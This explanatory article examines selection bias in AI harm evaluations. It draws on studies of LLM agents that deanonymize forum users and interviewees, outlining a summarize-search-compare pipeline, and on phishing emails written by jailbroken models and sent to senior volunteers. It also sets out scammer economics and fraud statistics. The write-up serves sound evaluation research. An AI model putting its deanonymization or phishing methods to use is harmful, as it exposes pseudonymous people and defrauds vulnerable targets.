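# Selection bias in AI harm evaluations that rely on consenting or easily labeled victims

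## What selection bias means in a harm evaluation

A harm evaluation tests how well someone can use an AI system to harm people, or how often the system itself harms them. Researchers might ask a model to work out a pseudonymous forum user's real name from their posts, send people scam emails that a model wrote, or measure how far a chatbot moves voters' opinions by arguing with them. Each test produces a number, such as the share of users the model named correctly, and readers tend to take that number as a measure of how exposed the public is.

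A harm evaluation tests a group of people or accounts, the evaluation sample, to support a claim about the population at risk, which is everyone who could suffer the harm outside the test. The claim holds only if the two groups are alike. Selection bias is any difference between the result in the sample and the result in the population at risk that comes from how the sample was formed. Harm evaluations are unusually prone to it because they need subjects whose outcomes someone can check, and most such subjects either agreed to take part or had already disclosed the information needed for the check.

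### Why ground truth about victims is scarce

Scoring a test requires ground truth, the verified answer to compare the result with, such as the real owner of an account. For some harms, obtaining that answer would itself cause the harm. To confirm a model's guess about a whistleblower's account, researchers would have to find out who the whistleblower is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots) can unmask people online. For ethical reasons, the researchers excluded truly pseudonymous accounts on the forums Hacker News and Reddit. They made one exception, for partly redacted interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published. Their system appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists, but they had to judge the matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

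The outcomes of fraud and manipulation are easier to observe, since a web server can log a click, but the difficulty is getting permission to deceive someone. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics by a US national commission (published by the Department of Health and Human Services as *Read the Belmont Report*), acknowledges that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that learning this may put people at risk. In most cases it still calls for subjects to take part voluntarily and with adequate information. It also calls for researchers to justify involving vulnerable people at all, and accepts that protecting some of them means excluding them. The people excluded may be the ones a fraudster would target.

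Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a US ethics board may waive consent, allowing researchers to study people who have not agreed beforehand, only if the research carries no more than minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. The waiver must also not harm subjects' rights or welfare, and researchers must inform subjects afterwards where appropriate. A study that sends people a fake scam link to a harmless page can meet those conditions, but one that tries to talk pensioners out of their savings could not. Evaluations of graver harms therefore have to rely more on volunteers or on milder substitutes for the harm.

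### How a person gets into the sample

A person appears in the results only if the researchers can reach them, there is an answer to check against, they agree to take part, they pass the screening, and they finish. If the people lost along the way are more vulnerable than those who stay, the measured harm will be too low, and if they are less vulnerable, it will be too high.

Selection bias first depends on whom a study can reach. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails (fraudulent messages meant to get the reader to click a link or give up information) to 108 senior volunteers, and 12 of them, or 11%, clicked at least once. The volunteers came from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Members of a computer club probably have more practice with email than an isolated person of the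 same age. If practice protects people, recruiting through the club lowered the click rate.

Choosing victims whose identities can be checked tends to bias results the other way, toward overstating the harm, at least in deanonymization. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 Hacker News users who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and had an AI agent search the web for the owners. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, a recall (the share of identifiable people whom an attack identifies correctly) of 67%. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were correct, was 90%, and it made no guess for most of the remaining users. Lermen and colleagues warn that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their own LinkedIn profiles may never have cared about anonymity.

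The direction of the bias from consent is harder to determine. A person who distrusts unexpected requests may turn down a study invitation and would also have ignored the scam. That would leave more trusting people in the sample and raise the click rate. Heiding and Lermen's seniors had all agreed to join a behavioral study on emails, so any such bias would have worked against the bias from the computer club. Their data cannot show which was larger.

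Screening is often a technical step that few readers notice. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them, keeping only users who had mentioned at least one film in both. This was reasonable because a method that uses only film preferences cannot match profiles with no film in common, but it also excluded the users on whom the attack was certain to fail. Among the remaining users, recall at 90% precision ranged from 3.1% for those with one shared film to 48.1% for those with ten or more. If the researchers had dropped as many users as they kept, recall across all users would be half the figure they reported.

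When part of a result depends on a later questionnaire, who completes it affects the result. In *Phishing in an Academic Community*, Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018) sent phishing emails to 1,350 randomly chosen students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, who did not know about the study, and 55% clicked. The researchers then invited everyone who had opened an email to fill in a survey. Among the 482 who did, 70% had clicked, so an estimate based only on the respondents would have overstated the click rate by 15 percentage points.

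Common-sense guesses about the direction of a bias, like the one in the computer club example, can be wrong. In the same study, 80% of survey respondents who said they understood what phishing is had clicked, against 28% of those who had never heard of it. The researchers had expected the reverse and had no convincing explanation.

### The size of the bias

The bias has an exact formula. For each person in the population at risk, let Y be 1 if the attack would harm them and 0 if it would not, and let S be 1 if they are in the sample and 0 if they are not. The product SY is 1 only for people who are both in the sample and harmed, so the harm rate in the sample is E(SY) / P(S = 1), where E means the average over the whole population and P(S = 1) is the share included. Subtract the population rate, E(Y), and put everything over one denominator:

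sample mean − population mean = [E(SY) − P(S = 1) × E(Y)] / P(S = 1) = Cov(S, Y) / P(S = 1)

The covariance, Cov(S, Y), is positive when harmed people are more likely than others to be in the sample, negative when they are less likely, and zero when inclusion is unrelated to harm. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, stresses that the identity is algebraic. It does not assume random sampling, so it holds for a list of volunteers as well as for a careful survey.

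A second form is easier to use. Suppose a share p of the population is in the sample, with harm rate a, and everyone else has harm rate b. The population rate is pa + (1 − p)b. Subtracting that from a leaves

bias = (1 − p) × (a − b)

or the share left out times the difference between the groups.

Suppose a test includes 5% of 100,000 forum accounts, and the attack unmasks 60% of those and would unmask 20% of the rest. That makes 3,000 accounts inside the sample and 19,000 outside it, so the true rate is 22%, but the test reports 60%. The bias is 0.95 × 40 = 38 points. Dividing the covariance between being in the sample and being unmasked by the share of accounts sampled gives the same result, 0.019 / 0.05 = 0.38. In practice, researchers don't observe the 20% rate, so they can't calculate this bias.

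Diaz and colleagues had data on both the students who answered their survey and those who did not, which is rare. Respondents made up 36% of the students, and 70% of them had clicked, compared with 46% of the 868 students who did not respond. Multiplying the share left out (0.64) by the difference in click rates (24 percentage points) gives about 15 points, which is the gap found above.

### Why a larger sample does not help

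Both forms of the bias depend on the share of the population left out and how different those people are, not on sample size. If the researchers in the forum example test 100 self-disclosing accounts, they get about 60%, give or take 10 points. If they test 5,000, the margin narrows to 1.4 points, but the estimate is still about 60% and still wrong. Covering more of the population reduces the bias, but slowly. A test that included half of all accounts would still be 20 points off if the 40-point difference remained.

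Even a very small correlation between inclusion and outcome can make a very large sample inaccurate. Meng rewrites the identity as a product of three terms: the correlation between inclusion and outcome, the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the share included, and the standard deviation of the outcome. For the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and having any voting preference recorded in survey data, meaning that Trump voters were very slightly less likely than others to be in the data. With 1% of eligible voters in the data, some 2.3 million people, the size of the error is roughly 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people would typically be as accurate.

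*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares survey estimates with official records. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among US adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4 points.

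### Rates, effects and rankings

The quantity discussed so far is an absolute rate, the share of people harmed. One example is the click-through rate, which is the share of recipients who open the link in a test email. Many evaluations require a less demanding measurement.

A treatment effect is the difference in outcome between people exposed to something and comparable people who were not. Suppose 30% of volunteers click on an email that a model wrote and 20% click on one that a person wrote, while the figures for everyone else would be 15% and 5%. Both of the volunteers' rates are 15 points too high for the public, but the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the effect of 10 points is correct. If the figures for everyone else were 15% and 10%, their effect would be 5 points and the volunteers' result would overstate it, though the ratio of 1.5 would still hold. The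 two-group formula still applies, with the difference between the groups' effects in place of the difference between their rates. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the volunteers, but it doesn't ensure that other people would respond the same way.

A ranking of models or methods depends on a still weaker assumption, that the order is the same inside and outside the sample. Lermen and colleagues give some support for this. At 99% precision, their LLM pipeline had a recall of 45.1% when matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts but 2.8% in the film test. With a sixteenfold difference, neither figure is useful as a general rate. But the pipeline beat the older, non-LLM technique by a wide margin in every setting.

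Selection bias can distort a comparison between attacks that work about equally well. Diaz and colleagues used three different emails, including a fake PayPal bill and a fake notice from the university's IT department. Among all the students who received them, these two had similar click rates, 45% for the PayPal bill and 42% for the IT notice. Among survey respondents, the rates were 46% and 75%. Of the students who opened the IT notice, 61% of those who clicked later answered the survey, compared with only 17% of those who didn't click. For the PayPal email, the shares were 23% and 26%. Answering the survey depended on clicking for one email and hardly at all for the other, so the bias could not cancel out when the two were compared.

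Statisticians had much the same argument over the Facebook survey. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied to Bradley and colleagues that the survey performed well for its intended goals, and that a measure built on Meng's correlation assesses only its use for estimating a population figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) likewise looks for cases where the survey can still track relative changes. Bradley and colleagues had already pointed out that in March 2021 the survey's ranking of states by vaccination barely agreed with the official one (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), and that its error grew over the following months, which distorts trends as well. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, so a biased sample can rank well, but someone has to check whether it does.

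### Selection and the awareness of being studied

The formulas above assume that a person's outcome in the test would be the same outside it. But people who know they are in a study may behave differently, which is a separate problem from which people take part. Epidemiologists call this a trial engagement effect. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) uses "engagement" for both the invitation and the participation, and notes that the effects of being observed are often called Hawthorne effects, after a factory near Chicago where productivity rose among closely supervised workers.

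*Phishing for the Truth* isolates this kind of effect. In a role-play experiment, 117 participants managed 50 emails, and the researchers told only half of them that the study was about phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better. Both halves came from the same pool of recruits, so a difference in who signed up is unlikely to explain the result. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure such effects, nearly all in the health sciences. Twelve reported some statistically significant effect, but the studies differed too much for the review to draw firm conclusions about its size or causes.

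The two errors add together, so they can partly cancel when they have opposite signs. Suppose the harm in the forum example is clicking on a scam, and the true rate is still 22%. People in the sample would click 60% of the time if they didn't know about the test, but knowing about it lowers their rate to 35%. Selection adds 38 points and awareness subtracts 25, leaving a total error of 13 points, which makes the test look far more accurate than it is.

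A study can avoid the effects of participants' awareness and still have a selected sample. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reports on simulated phishing emails sent to a company's employees, who learned of the study only afterwards, when 14 opted out. This design avoids the effects of awareness, but everyone in the sample still worked for the same employer. Heiding and Lermen's seniors knew they were in a study on emails, which the authors think may have made them more cautious than usual.

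Awareness of being studied, like selection, can bias an estimated rate without biasing an estimated treatment effect. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, prove that trial data can yield the average effect of a treatment outside the trial even when taking part changes people's outcomes, provided that taking part does not also change the treatment's effect. The outcome levels outside the trial remain unknown. The proof also requires that recorded traits account for the relevant differences between participants and others, and that every kind of person in the population at risk has some chance of being in the sample (overlap).

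It is doubtful that phishing tests meet the main condition. The informed participants in *Phishing for the Truth* got better at telling phishing from genuine email, rather than just becoming more suspicious of every message. If their extra care helps them catch clumsy scams more than polished ones, an evaluation comparing a weak model's emails with a strong model's will also get the difference wrong.

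## Naming the people at risk before choosing a sample

To judge the size of a selection bias, researchers need to describe the population at risk as well as the sample. They know who their volunteers were, but they often describe the population only as "seniors" or "users". A usable description specifies the harm, the attacker, the people and the period.

The claim that AI phishing emails fool 11% of older people is a careless reading of the result Heiding and Lermen got from their volunteers. A fuller version might read: "Of US residents over 60 who receive a fake bank email written with a public AI model during 2027, a certain share will type in their password." This is long-winded, but it makes clear that a computer-club member who clicks on an offer of free coffee is evidence about a different question.

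Who is at risk depends largely on the harm. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People aged 60 and over filed at least 45% of the complaints about fake technical support. For sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, people under 30 filed just over half of the complaints that gave an age. Yet people aged 60 and over lost the most money to sextortion, $14.9 million compared with $1.3 million for those under 20. The choice of whom to study therefore also depends on whether an evaluator measures sextortion by money lost or by the number of people threatened.

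Harms that are easy to test, such as phishing, may not be the ones that cost people the most. Phishing was the most common complaint to the FBI from people over 60, with 48,064 cases, but it accounted for only 1% of the money they lost. Investment fraud accounted for 45%, with 16,926 complaints and an average loss of about $208,000. The 1% probably understates the role of phishing, because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type and may count a fraud that began with a phishing email as investment fraud. Even then, clicking a phishing link is at most the first step in the frauds that cost older people the most.

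The period matters because fraud changes quickly. Investment complaints from the over-60s rose from 6,443 in 2023 to 16,926 in 2025. The attacker is the easiest item to forget because researchers play that role in the test. An abusive former partner may spend months trying to find one person's account, while a criminal gang will move on to someone easier. Researchers who test a random sample are in effect modeling an attacker who picks victims at random, which few real attackers do.

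### How scammers choose their victims

Many scam emails tell a story about a fortune stuck in West Africa, which most recipients immediately recognize as a fraud. In one online catalog of these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Naming a less notorious place would draw more replies, but Herley (2012) proposes in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that scammers don't want as many replies as possible.

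Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but every reply starts a long correspondence, sometimes with phone calls. People who reply and later back out waste the scammer's time. An absurd story keeps most of them from replying. The few who still reply did not recognize the scam, look it up or ask a sensible relative about it, and they are the most likely to pay.

The argument has a simple mathematical core. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the scammer's net gain from one of them, and C the cost of a correspondence that comes to nothing. Corresponding with everyone is profitable only if dG is greater than (1 − d)C, which rearranges to

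d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, targeting everyone is profitable only when the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise the scammer has to be selective. Herley supposes that scammers can rank people, imperfectly, by how promising they look, and that they work down the ranking until the next person is no longer worth the effort. In one example, the ranking places a person who would pay above one who wouldn't 90% of the time, and a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure. If 10% of the population would pay, the scammer profits most by targeting 82% of those who would pay. If only 1% would pay, that share falls to 34%, and the rest escape because finding them costs too much.

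This is a model, and the evidence from the emails is thin, because the count of Nigerian stories would look the same if scammers copied each other's templates. But the main lesson for a harm evaluation requires only that attackers care about their costs. If researchers sent the Nigerian email to a random sample, hardly anyone would reply, and they might conclude that it was harmless, even though the scammer wants a low response rate. Researchers who refine an email until it gets the most clicks may also be imitating an attacker who would lose money.

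### What cheap conversation changes

AI could make C much smaller. Heiding and Lermen argue that language models let attackers keep up a believable conversation for days or weeks, although their test used only single emails. The FBI describes investment scammers using AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target.

Herley's formula gives an idea of the effect. If 1% of people would pay and each failed conversation becomes ten times cheaper, with nothing else changed, the most profitable plan targets about 80% of the people who would pay, up from 34%. The number of victims more than doubles, even though nobody has become more gullible and the AI is no more persuasive than the person it replaced. An evaluation that measured only the AI's persuasiveness would miss the entire increase.

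If scammers could converse with targets at almost no cost, they would no longer need an absurd story to screen out people who won't pay. Herley notes that a more believable email would attract more people who go on to pay, and that it is unprofitable only because it also attracts so many who don't. The new victims would include people who would have deleted the Nigerian email. The population at risk from AI-run fraud is therefore probably broader than the one earlier frauds caught, so a sample built to resemble past victims could be too narrow.

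The change may be smaller, because scammers who empty bank accounts need people to move the money as well as conversations with victims. Some gangs also had cheap labor before they had AI. According to the FBI, organized criminals in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficking victims to do the work. These scams already depend on long, plausible conversations, and Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to them in 2025, more than to any other fraud. It is unclear how much AI will add to these scams.

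### Adding up the harm

Because attackers choose, a success rate is only one part of the harm. The expected total is a sum over everyone in the population:

expected harm = sum over people of P(targeted) × P(success if targeted) × loss

Suppose a population of 10,000 is 90% group A and 10% group B. Attackers target B three times as often as A, succeed with B four times as often, and take twenty times as much.

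| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of being targeted | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| People targeted | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Success if targeted | 5% | 20% | 8.75% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Loss per success | $100 | $2,000 | about $1,186 |
| Total loss | $4,500 | $120,000 | $124,500 |

This population has two defensible success rates. If researchers attacked everybody once, they would succeed with 6.5% of people (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%). Real attackers succeed 8.75% of the time, because a quarter of their attempts go to group B. Even a representative sample of people gives the first figure, so it would understate how often real attacks work.

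A sample with nobody from group B gives a success rate of 5%, fairly close to the true 6.5%, but it leaves out the people who bear about 96% of the loss. Even if researchers knew that attackers would target 1,200 people, a 5% success rate and a $100 loss per successful attack would lead them to predict a total loss of $6,000. The true total is about 21 times as high.

Even accurate population averages would make the estimate too low. The average chance of being targeted is 12%, the average success rate is 6.5% and the average potential loss is $290. Multiplying them gives $2.26 per person, but the true figure is $12.45. The gap arises because the people who are more likely to be targeted are also more likely to be successfully harmed and have more to lose.

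Even a random sample of 100 people would contain only about ten from group B, and the attack would succeed with about two of them. Nearly all of the estimated loss would then come from about two people. If researchers have reason to think that a group like B exists, they need to recruit its members deliberately.

Real losses are similarly concentrated. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) summarizes the latest annual report on older adults from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The 6% of older victims who reported losing $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money. In the FBI's data, too, about 6% of complainants over 60 had lost more than $100,000.

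The same sum works for harms other than fraud if we redefine its terms. In deanonymization, the loss from being named is close to zero for someone who reviews films under a nickname, but a dissident may go to prison and is also more likely to be targeted. When a chatbot itself does the harm, as in the severe cases reported among chatbot users, there is no attacker, so the first term becomes the chance that a person uses the chatbot in a dangerous way.

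### Why the people most at risk are hard to recruit

Some of the people in group B are past victims. Herley suggests that someone who has fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a second scam that promises to recover the money. In 2025 the FBI received 10,516 complaints about such recovery scams. Complainants over 60 reported losing $541 million, which may include what they lost in the first fraud. Other people at high risk are still being defrauded. FBI agents stopped one victim from selling her house to invest another $500,000, and found others investing money they needed for serious medical treatment.

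In 2025, the FBI notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and referred 38 of them, about one in a hundred, to a specialist for suicide intervention. Running even a harmless imitation of a scam on such victims would be hard to justify. An ethics board could hardly call the risk minimal, so researchers would need their consent beforehand.

A request for consent can look like a recovery scam, because both arrive as unexpected messages from an institution that takes an interest in someone's losses. In 2025 the FBI warned the public about scammers impersonating its complaint center. Victims who have learned to be careful may well ignore a genuine invitation from a university. A list of those who accept would also be worth stealing, because it would identify people known to be easy to defraud.

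Interviews arranged through a victim-support organization are safer. They can show how attackers approached people and how much the attackers took, which helps with two terms of the sum, but they can't give the success rate because the attack worked on everyone interviewed.

### Recorded victims as a substitute

The people at risk are hard to recruit, so records of people who have already suffered the harm seem a natural substitute. Many such records exist for fraud against older Americans. In 2025, the FBI received 201,266 complaints from people aged 60 and over, 37% more than in 2024, with losses of $7.7 billion, up 59%. The FTC's figure for losses in the same age group and year is $3 billion, according to Inland News Today, up from $2.4 billion in 2024 and $600 million in 2020.

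The FBI's and FTC's totals for losses among people over 60 differ by a factor of more than two, which is a reason for caution about both. This group accounts for 37% of all losses reported to the FBI but only 19% of those reported to the FTC, based on $3 billion in losses and the all-ages total in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Some of the difference in shares may come from reports that don't state an age. But the agencies also receive reports from different people, so a researcher who used the FBI's database to define the population at risk would get a noticeably older one than a researcher who used the FTC's.

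Most victims are missing from the data. The FTC estimates that older adults' true losses in 2025 were between a little over $13 billion and $119.5 billion, so the $3 billion they reported could be anywhere from a fortieth to more than a fifth of the total. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that underreporting is poorly understood, particularly for large losses. This matters a great deal because people who lost at least $100,000 account for about $2.1 billion of the reported $3 billion. Their true losses would be $4.2 billion if half of them report and $84 billion if one in forty does.

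A common way to correct for underreporting is to multiply the reported losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) relays an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, 7.1 times the FBI's total. The group's figures for cryptocurrency fraud and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have used one multiplier throughout. A single multiplier raises the total without changing each type of fraud's share of it. If victims of romance scams report less often than victims of fake shops, they remain just as underrepresented.

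Many victims cannot report because they don't know anything has happened. When the FBI contacted those 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% were unaware that someone was scamming them. The fake trading platforms show them profits, and they tend to discover the truth only when they try to withdraw their money. The operation aimed to reach people while the fraud was still going on, so the figure doesn't mean that 78% of all fraud victims never find out. But if researchers had asked these people whether they were victims of fraud, nearly four in five would presumably have said no and been recorded as unharmed. Other victims know but keep quiet, and the FBI says that shame and fear often stop victims of sextortion from reporting it.

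Complaint data are therefore another easily labeled sample, because the victims identify themselves, much like the Hacker News users who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. To file a complaint, a person has to realize that a crime took place, know where to report it and be willing to tell a stranger. The most isolated and most thoroughly deceived victims are the least likely to do all three.

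Differences in reporting rates make comparisons between groups unreliable. The FTC found that in 2023 adults over 60 were less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud. Older people may be harder to fool, or those who are fooled may be less likely to report it. Suppose fraudsters fool 10% of younger adults and 20% of older adults, but 10% of the younger victims report it and only 4% of the older ones do. Then 1% of younger adults and 0.8% of older adults will report fraud, and the older group will look slightly safer even though its risk is twice as high.

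Trends have the same weakness. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while those from everyone else fell by half. A change in how people file complaints, or in how many state their age, seems a likelier explanation than a seventeenfold rise in the risk to older people while the risk to everyone else halved. Stating an age is optional, and about a fifth of all complaints in 2025 didn't include one.

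The labeling problem is worse for AI, because the better the imitation, the fewer of its victims will be labeled as victims of AI. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. It applies that label to any complaint that mentions AI, which would presumably include one about shares in a fake AI company. It would miss a victim who spent three months talking to a language model and believed it was a person. Investment losses with a reported AI connection were $632 million, compared with more than $8 billion in investment losses overall. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims don't realize how much AI was involved. Some of the gap must be fraud that didn't use AI, but it's impossible to tell from the complaints how much.

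Complaints also don't show how often a fraud succeeds, because they record some of the people it worked on and almost none of those who ignored it. They are more useful for showing whom a sample leaves out. At least 12,444 people over 60 told the FBI that they had lost more than $100,000 in 2025. If none of the volunteers in a fraud test has that much to lose, the test includes nobody from group B, however incomplete the complaints are.

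## Building ground truth for deanonymization tests

Unlike fraud, which leaves complaints, deanonymization often leaves no record because its victims may never find out. Researchers therefore can't start from a list of known victims and have to build their own list of accounts and owners. Each way of doing this selects different people. Researchers can collect accounts whose owners gave their real names and then delete the names, split one person's account in two and try to match the halves, guess who owns truly pseudonymous accounts and check the guesses by hand, or ask for volunteers.

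### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset*, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their algorithm compares what the attacker knows with every record, gives more weight to films that few people have rated, and picks the best match. It makes no guess if the best match is not clearly better than the runner-up. Eight ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

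The researchers had ground truth automatically because they took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records. Any subscriber in the data could serve as a target, so the choice of people introduced little bias. The weak point was the assumption that an attacker would know eight of the target's ratings. A real attacker would have to get them somewhere, such as the film website IMDb, where some people post ratings under their own names. According to an editor's note at the data-mining site KDnuggets (2007), the researchers tried a few dozen IMDb users and found a strong match for two.

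The two matches among a few dozen IMDb users also can't be used to estimate recall. Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so most of those users probably had no record to find. When a target has no record, the algorithm might match them to a stranger instead. To test for this, the researchers deleted a target's record and ran the algorithm again. With enough information about the target, it usually returned no match.

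The KDnuggets editor concluded that the method might expose only a very few people. The paper had already argued that the question was whether the data put any subscriber's privacy at risk, not the average subscriber's. Selection bias doesn't threaten that kind of claim, since one real match proves it, but it does matter when estimating how many people are exposed.

A few facts that are not unique on their own can together identify a person, an idea that Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace back at least 60 years in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*. Older attacks mostly needed those facts as structured data, such as ratings and dates, but LLMs can extract them from ordinary prose. LLM agents also do well at matching structured data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents identified 79.2% of people on the sparsest version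 of the Netflix problem, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

### Accounts that link to a real name

Lermen and colleagues relied heavily on people who had already publicly revealed which accounts were theirs. Besides having an agent search the web for the 338 Hacker News users described earlier, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each owner's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. One model summarizes what people have written about themselves, a search picks out the most similar candidates, and other models compare them and either choose one or abstain. The attack also gives each guess a confidence score and withholds guesses that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes its guesses more reliable but less frequent. At 90% precision it found 54% of the accounts, while an adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1%.

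The paper's six tests with known answers gave very different results.

| Test | People | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users with LinkedIn links, agent searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit academics whose usernames reveal their real names, agent | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users who posted their LinkedIn page for résumé advice, agent | 36 | 25% | 90% |
| LinkedIn profiles matched to Hacker News accounts | 987 | 54% | 90% |
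| Reddit users split by film forum | 9,781 | 8.5% | 90% |
| Reddit users split by time | 5,000 | 67% | 90% |

Everyone in the first three rows had disclosed their identity, yet recall ranged from 25% to 67%. Lermen and colleagues suggest that the people who wanted résumé advice mostly discussed general software topics, so little distinguished them after direct identifiers were removed. Since recall varies this much among people who disclose their identity, there is little reason to expect any of these figures to hold for people who don't.

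Few people disclose so much. The 987 profiles led to 995 accounts, about 1.1% of the Hacker News users in the pool. In *Sampling Labelled Profile Data for Identity Resolution*, Edwards, Wattam and colleagues mention an earlier dataset of 93,169 profiles that contained only 462 links between accounts of the same person. A sample that covers 1% of a population leaves out 99%, so its bias is 99% of the difference between self-linkers and everyone else.

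Lermen and colleagues suspect that some of this difference remains after an LLM removes the identifiers, because people who link their accounts may share more than they would under a true pseudonym. The LLM deleted names, personal websites, usernames and code repositories, but kept universities, colleagues' names, local businesses and hobbies. A stripped account can therefore still reveal where its owner studied and which café they go to, details that someone guarding a pseudonym might never have written.

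The stripping can also make the test too hard, because some pseudonymous users post a link to their own code and the test deletes that clue. But an attacker hardly needs AI to follow a link, so this matters less for judging what AI adds.

Tests of older methods had a similar weakness. According to *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (2015), earlier studies had shown accurate matching only on sampled datasets. That left open how reliable the matching would be across whole networks.

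To measure the bias from self-linking, researchers would need pairs of accounts whose owners had not publicly linked them. Many social networks used to let anyone with a list of email addresses look up the matching profiles, whether or not the owners had posted a link. Edwards and colleagues explain that Facebook and others ended these lookups because of privacy concerns. This has made it harder to measure how exposed users are.

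### One account split in two

Splitting an account's posts into two sets gives labels known to be correct without requiring anyone to disclose a name. In the film test described earlier, Lermen and colleagues separated each Reddit user's posts in a large general film forum from those in more specialized ones. For the time test, they cut each user's history in two, discarded a year of comments around the cut, and tried to match the earlier half to the later one among 10,000 candidates. These samples can include truly pseudonymous people, which makes them better than samples of self-linked accounts.

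The drawback is that the sample favors people who write a lot. Users in the time test had to have been active for at least three years and to have written at least 200 comments, with 100 on each side of the gap. These requirements exclude an account that someone opened to write about an abusive boss and abandoned after a week. They also raise recall, because an attack can use more evidence when people write more.

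The people in these tests also had no reason to keep the two halves apart. People often open a secret second account to write things that don't fit the first one, and they may avoid mentioning the same town or job in both. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently on truly separate platforms.

Other features of the tests lower recall. The attack saw only part of what each person had written, while a real attacker could use all of it. In the film test it had little besides opinions about films, which is probably the main reason recall was 8.5% there and 67% in the time test. The time test probably overstates the danger for people who deliberately keep two accounts apart, but it may be about right for a talkative user who has forgotten an old account.

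Matching two halves of an account also doesn't reveal who owns it. A match identifies the person only if one of the matched accounts already carries a real name, so these tests measure one step of the harm.

### Checking guesses by hand

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work, withholding participants' names and redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the 125 scientists interviewed. A model first picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and an agent then searched the web for the publications. The agent reported very high confidence for seven. Li read the interviews alongside the papers and accepted six, because the methods, results, timing and makeup of the team all agreed. The main project in the seventh interview seemed to be still under review.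 The agent had found other papers by much the same team, so it may have been close, but Li counted the case as a failure.

Li matched six of the 24 interviews that a model had already judged to mention something findable. That is 25% of those interviews, but only 5% of all 125 scientists. A match also doesn't always identify one person. Some of Li's matches were to single-author dissertations, which do, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Lermen and colleagues later matched nine scientists in the same interviews, or 7% of the 125.

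In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, most of them with non-scientists. They ran the search up to four times for each promising interview and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times, with high confidence at least twice. Forty-three interviews (3.4%) passed, and the rate was higher among scientists than among other workers. Hand-checking favors people whose work is publicly described in enough detail for a stranger to compare it with the interview.

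All these checks are limited because they use the same kind of evidence as the guess. If two chemists fit a description and only one has a web page, the agent will find that one, and a careful reader may well agree. Repeating the search helps with random errors but not with this kind, because the agent can find the same wrong chemist four times. The precision of hand-checked matches could therefore be lower than it looks. The number of matches probably undercounts identifiable people, because researchers discard correct guesses that they cannot confirm. Nobody can calculate recall, because nobody knows how many of the other 1,207 participants an attacker could have found.

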